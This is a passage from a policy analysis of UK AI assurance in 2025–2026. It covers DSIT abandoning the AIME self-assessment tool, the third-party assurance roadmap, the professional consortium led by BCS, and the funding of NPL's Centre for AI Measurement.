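One of DSIT's two reasons for changing course was that AIME's scope was too broad, because it took no account of an organisation's size or role and so "struggled to meet the diverse needs of different users". This is a fair summary of the criticism, but the critics mostly wanted DSIT to fix the tool. Separate routes for different kinds of organisation would have met their main complaint, and the decision tree DSIT was already planning was well suited to providing them. A first question about whether the firm builds or buys AI would have let a shop with a chatbot skip the pages on training data. DSIT called separate routes a recurring theme and said it would consider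 them for future guidance, but it never explained why they would not work for AIME.

DSIT could have made a reasonable case for the decision, but did not. Proper routes through the form would each have needed their own ratings and recommendations as well as new skip instructions, and small firms that only use AI would have needed different questions in plainer English. Guidance for one group is cheaper to write and keep up to date. The SMEs that tried the draft for ICAEW also gave DSIT some reason to doubt that its intended users would finish the form. The cost of the work or a change in ministers' priorities may also have influenced the decision, but DSIT mentions neither. Judging by what DSIT published, the consultation supports redesigning the tool much more strongly than abandoning it.

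### BridgeAI as the alternative

The other reason was that help already existed. DSIT gave the example of BridgeAI, a £100 million programme run by the government's innovation agency, Innovate UK, to get more businesses using AI. The programme had supported more than 5,000 organisations by the end of 2025, according to Innovate UK's *Bridging the AI divide* (2026). It concentrates on sectors where AI use is low. Innovate UK's *BridgeAI* page lists agriculture and food processing, construction, the creative industries, and transport, logistics and warehousing, none of which covers a recruitment firm with a CV screener.

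DSIT referred specifically to BridgeAI's adoption framework, set out in Innovate UK's *Support for all stages on your AI journey*. The framework divides AI adoption into four phases (strategy, data, build and implement), with accompanying courses, videos and reports. Some of these cover governance, including a recording on AI standards for SMEs and a course on bias. A manager could learn a lot from them, but the framework does not take a firm through its own practices and show it what is missing, which was the purpose of AIME. BridgeAI's separate AI Adoption Toolkit comes closer because it lets businesses benchmark their readiness to adopt AI, though this is not the same as assessing how well they manage it.

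The programme's direct help with governance is good but reaches few firms. The standards body BSI trained 171 SMEs in standards for information security, risk management and AI management. Innovate UK's figures suggest that these were at most about 3% of the organisations BridgeAI supported. BSI's AI management qualification went to 37 organisations. Another 20 SMEs each received three days of advice from a BSI consultant, who compared their practices with the standards and drew up a plan. Scientific advisers from the Alan Turing Institute helped 252 companies, from 483 applications, with governance as one of several possible topics. Three days with a consultant would help a company far more than a tick-box form, but any company in the country could have used the form.

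A Federation of Small Businesses survey, reported in CyberSmart's *AI Essentials* (2026), also suggests that existing support is not reaching many people. A fifth of small businesses did not know where to start with AI, and only 4% of those adopting technology had received help from a government-funded service. CyberSmart sells cyber security services to small firms, so it has an interest in new schemes of this kind. It proposed a free toolkit that gives each firm a few tailored actions at a time, modelled on one from the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's research with 2,500 users found that this interactive approach prompted more action than static guidance. If the same holds for AI, DSIT should be wary of replacing an interactive tool with a document.

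### Guidance since February 2026

No guidance that DSIT presents as AIME's successor had come to light by early December 2026. The consultation page links to none. The government has issued or planned several related products, but none of them is a short governance guide for small firms that use AI:

- DSIT's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* is a workbook for "anyone involved in AI projects", including people who design or procure AI products.
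- A 2026 written answer published by UK Parliament directs SMEs to a European standard on AI cyber security, and says that officials are still working out whether further guidance is needed. It deals only with security.
- Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* includes a plan to update the government's advice on buying AI in April 2026. That advice is for public sector teams and would not oblige their suppliers to assess themselves.

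## The platform's later history and the turn to independent assurers, 2025–2026

By early December 2026, two years after DSIT announced the AI Assurance Platform, no dedicated website for it had been found, nor any statement that the project had ended. DSIT published a decision on AIME but stopped mentioning the platform.

The nearest thing to a hub is still *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a GOV.UK collection that predates the announcement. Its four headings cover data-driven innovation, an AI Assurance Toolkit, a standard that helps public bodies explain the algorithms they use, and research into public attitudes. The page lists neither the platform nor AIME. It also omits the Terminology Tool for Responsible AI and the assurance guidance for financial services that DSIT had planned, and no published version of either has been found. Either could exist under another name, but a small business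 would struggle to find it.

The collection of case studies from assurance firms still exists. DSIT gave it a new page, *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* (2025), in January 2025, and *Document type*, an index of GOV.UK pages, lists 75 entries in the collection.

Two later DSIT publications confirm the change of direction, since neither mentions the platform or AIME. The first is the September 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, one of the four actions DSIT had announced alongside the platform. The second, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), is a January progress report on the government's 50-point AI strategy. It cites the roadmap, an innovation fund and a new measurement centre as evidence of progress on assurance. In July 2026, a new prime minister's government replaced DSIT with a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, kept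 his portfolio.

### Four barriers for independent assurers

AIME was a self-assessment tool for businesses, while the roadmap is for firms that assess others. DSIT identified four obstacles facing these firms.

The first was quality. Certificates in AI assurance skills already existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The technical standards for AI systems were also unfinished, so it was unclear what auditors should check a system against.

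Assurance firms also struggled to recruit. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Governance auditors need more leadership and strategy skills, while model testers need deeper technical knowledge. Firms mostly trained their own staff because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use.

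The third barrier was access to information. Some assurance services need only documents, while others need access to a model's inner workings. Clients may refuse to share training data for commercial reasons, or may create a security risk by sharing more than the auditor needs. DSIT described several remedies, including secure environments where outsiders can test a model, which the AI Security Institute had piloted with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. DSIT chose the mildest remedy, which was to map the information each type of service requires and use the results to inform voluntary guidelines later.

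Those guidelines would be for firms that use assurance services. They might help an auditor whose client built the system, but they might help less when a recruitment firm has bought its CV screener, because the vendor holds the data and has not hired the auditor. DSIT said it would explore ways to put the guidelines into practice, but did not say whether this would include vendors.

The last barrier was limited innovation. AI was advancing quickly and would need new testing methods, but investors had little incentive to fund them and outside assurers had little insight into how developers build their systems.

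### Certifying people, methods or firms

DSIT compared three ways to help customers tell a good assurer from a bad one. It could support a profession, with certification or registration for individuals. It could encourage a quality mark for particular methods, such as a bias audit. Or it could rely on accreditation, in which UKAS confirms that an organisation is competent to test, inspect or certify.

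The case for a profession is that it would give customers some evidence of an auditor's competence and give people a reason to train. DSIT's model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a common standard of competence for the cyber security industry and recognises specialisms within it. However, a profession depends on courses and qualifications that mostly don't exist yet. It is also hard to say where AI assurance ends and data science, cyber security or privacy work begins. DSIT thought it might be premature to set up a regulated industry body.

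Certifying methods would give customers more information about what they were buying. Two bias audits done to the same standard should be comparable, and a certificate based on an international standard could help British firms sell abroad. But certification takes time and money. DSIT cited a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, which found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed out because of the price. Another difficulty is that auditors combine methods differently for each client. Certifying a method as it stands at one point in time could also discourage auditors from improving it, or give the impression that experts agree on it when they do not.

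Accreditation has the advantage of an established institution, UKAS, which runs a public register where customers can look up certification bodies. Its accreditation is also respected in other countries. But assurance firms offer such different services that a single set of requirements would be hard to write, and DSIT found few standards to base one on.

This third route has nonetheless progressed faster than DSIT's account might suggest. UKAS reported in September 2025 that seven certification bodies were close to completing accreditation to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and another twelve were applying. Certification against that standard covers much of what AIME does, but with an outside assessor. It is far more demanding, so it is little help to the small firms AIME was meant for.

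DSIT chose professionalisation because it thought the market was too immature for the other two options. This doesn't fully explain the choice, because DSIT had said much the same about a regulated profession. Professionalisation has the advantage that work can start with a code of ethics and a list of skills before technical standards are finished. An auditor can also adopt a better method without having to certify it again.

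The weakness of certifying auditors is that it doesn't assess the AI systems they audit. A certified auditor who lacks access to a CV screener's training data may still miss bias in the tool. DSIT ruled certification of AI products out of scope, though it said its approach could complement such a scheme.

Outside reaction was mostly friendly. In *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (ICAEW, 2025), ICAEW's head of tech policy, Esther Mallowah, welcomed the attention to independence, competence and ethics. She added that assurers could already apply standards such as ISAE 3000, which accountants use for assurance work, though it was debatable whether these were sufficient. If she is right, the shortage of standards is less severe for governance audits than for technical tests. An Imperial College London report on defence and security called for certification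 schemes for assurance providers, closer to the routes DSIT postponed.

BCS was the most enthusiastic, saying in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* that the roadmap reflected its members' "long-standing recommendations". It has a stake in the outcome because registering IT professionals is part of its business. BCS wants the government to require AI practitioners to register, which goes further than DSIT's policy.

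### The consortium

In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, DSIT launched a consortium to build the profession. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, as chair and the chief executive of BCS as vice chair. The other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. Two independent experts, Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith, complete the core group.

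techUK runs a separate advisory group for industry. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the group connects the consortium with companies that build assurance tools and with those that buy AI. No member of the core group specifically represents small businesses.

DSIT set the consortium three tasks for its first year in the roadmap. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists five workstreams:

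| Workstream | Due in the first year | In DSIT's roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of the skills assurers need | Yes |
| Code of ethics and registration | A voluntary code and a process for registration | Code in the first year, registration later |
| Information access | Requirements for different types of assurance | Yes |
| Data standards and international alignment | Recommendations | Not a first-year task |
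| Building the profession | A vision paper and recommendations on growth | Later stage |

The most important change is to the timing of registration. DSIT wanted the code and the skills framework in place before anyone designed a scheme for registering or certifying assurers, probably beginning with auditors. The consortium is working on the code and the registration process together, and BCS calls a professional register "a likely mechanism" for showing that people follow the code. This could produce a usable scheme sooner, but it could also mean that people are registered for agreeing to follow the code before anyone has settled what they need to know.

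The consortium's initial term is one year, so its work should be due around June 2027. techUK reported in *One year on* (2026), the programme for an event on 28 September, that work was under way on the code, the skills framework and the map of information needs, but that the industry still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. The event was meant to test the consortium's progress against practitioners' experience. By early December, no account of what the practitioners said and no published draft of any of the three documents had been found.

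### The £11 million fund

The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to identify and address the risks of highly capable AI. DSIT said the first round would open for applications in spring 2026, and repeated the date in its January progress report. DSIT had previously run a smaller competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which ended in March 2025 and awarded just over £500,000 to four teams working on bias audits in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education.

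By the time of the progress report, DSIT had committed a similar amount of money to another project. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice, records a contract with NPL signed on 21 January. It is worth £10.5 million before VAT (£12.6 million with VAT) and runs from April 2026 to March 2030. NPL is to research methods of evaluating AI, help companies develop and validate assurance products, and share knowledge across the industry. Its targets include at least three research outputs a year, which is modest for a centre that will receive about £2.6 million annually.

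DSIT awarded NPL the contract without a competitive process, citing an "absence of competition for technical reasons" and a lack of reasonable alternatives. That justification is plausible for measurement science, since NPL is the national measurement institute. It is less convincing for helping start-ups bring products to market, which other organisations also do.

It is unclear whether the contract used up the fund. When the government announced the Centre on 29 January, NPL described it as "a cornerstone of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund" that would meet the fund's objectives. If the £10.5 million contract is paid from the £11 million fund, about £500,000 is left, enough for another competition the size of the Fairness Innovation Challenge, but if the fund also has to cover VAT, it is £1.6 million short.

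Ministers have not clarified this. On 3 March, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra described the support available to assurance start-ups and mentioned the Centre but not the fund. A week later Narayan listed the £11 million fund and the Centre as separate steps.

No open funding round had been found by early December 2026. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), a July entry in a database of AI policies, lists the fund as "active", but gives its start year as 2023, two years before DSIT announced it. In its September programme, techUK still planned to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The most likely explanation is that most of the money went to NPL and that any competition will be small and late, though only a budget document could confirm this.

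Assurance firms may be able to seek other funding from the *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, which lists "AI Trust Integrity and Assurance" among its six focus areas. Its grants pay for creating new assets but not for a firm's ordinary running costs.

### Can voluntary measures create demand?

Almost all of the roadmap's actions concern the supply of assurance. DSIT no longer has the platform to raise demand, and it does not require government suppliers to complete AIME, so it is mainly hoping that customers will buy more assurance once they can trust the people who sell it.

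techUK argues that demand is already growing. It says that investors ask for evidence of assurance before they put money into a company, insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. These are real incentives, and none of them needs a new law. But techUK gives no figures for how common they are, and its members include companies that sell assurance. The incentives are also strongest for firms that seek investment or large contracts. A shop with a chatbot may never meet any of them.

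Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) wrote *Going pro?* for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. They interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees saw regulation as a significant driver of professionalisation, but thought market forces could also help while governments were deregulating. They broadly supported certification, but disagreed about who should provide it and warned that it might not make practice consistent enough to be effective. Groves and her colleagues concluded that certification was "not a silver bullet". Because the sample was small and most interviewees had an interest in the industry's growth, the study is better evidence of assurers' concerns than of what customers will pay for.

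For a market without legal pressure, they advised showing clients how assurance helps their business and using procurement to encourage adoption. DSIT had the same idea about procurement in 2024, but lost its main means of carrying it out when it dropped AIME.

They also define independence more strictly than DSIT does. In their glossary, an auditor who has a contract with the company being audited is "second-party", and a third-party auditor has no such contract, although they admit that the distinction can blur in practice. By that definition, much of the market DSIT calls third-party is second-party, because the client chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who depends on a client for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The consortium's code is supposed to cover independence, but it is voluntary, so auditors who reject it can still sell audits.

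*Going pro?* came out in July 2025, two months before the roadmap, so it warns about professionalisation in general and does not assess DSIT's plan. No direct reply from DSIT has come to light. The institute has since joined the consortium, and Groves said at the launch that it would give practitioners "much-needed professional support", but the institute remains critical of the wider field. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports that a later study by the institute found limited evidence that current assurance methods work, and continued reliance on self-assessment. Better evidence would give customers a stronger reason to pay, and NPL's Centre is better placed than a code of ethics to supply it.

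British firms already sell assurance without a general legal duty, so some demand exists, though part of it comes from laws elsewhere. As Groves and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act and a New York City law have both encouraged assurance, and the British government's own portfolio includes a bias audit designed for the New York law. The low awareness of Cyber Essentials is also discouraging. The evidence supports using voluntary measures to help willing buyers choose, but not to persuade unwilling ones. A legal duty would create buyers much faster, but many of them would want the cheapest audit that satisfied the law, which is a good reason to establish professional standards first.

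Such a duty does not look close. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models, but a witness complained in evidence published by UK Parliament that the consultation on a bill had slipped and that its expected scope was too narrow to deal with existing systems. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator, and criticised developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Two weeks later, Lord Wood of Anfield restated the government's position that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the UK's framework.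 The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree first that humans must keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common safeguards through its 2027 G20 presidency before it introduces a dedicated law at home.
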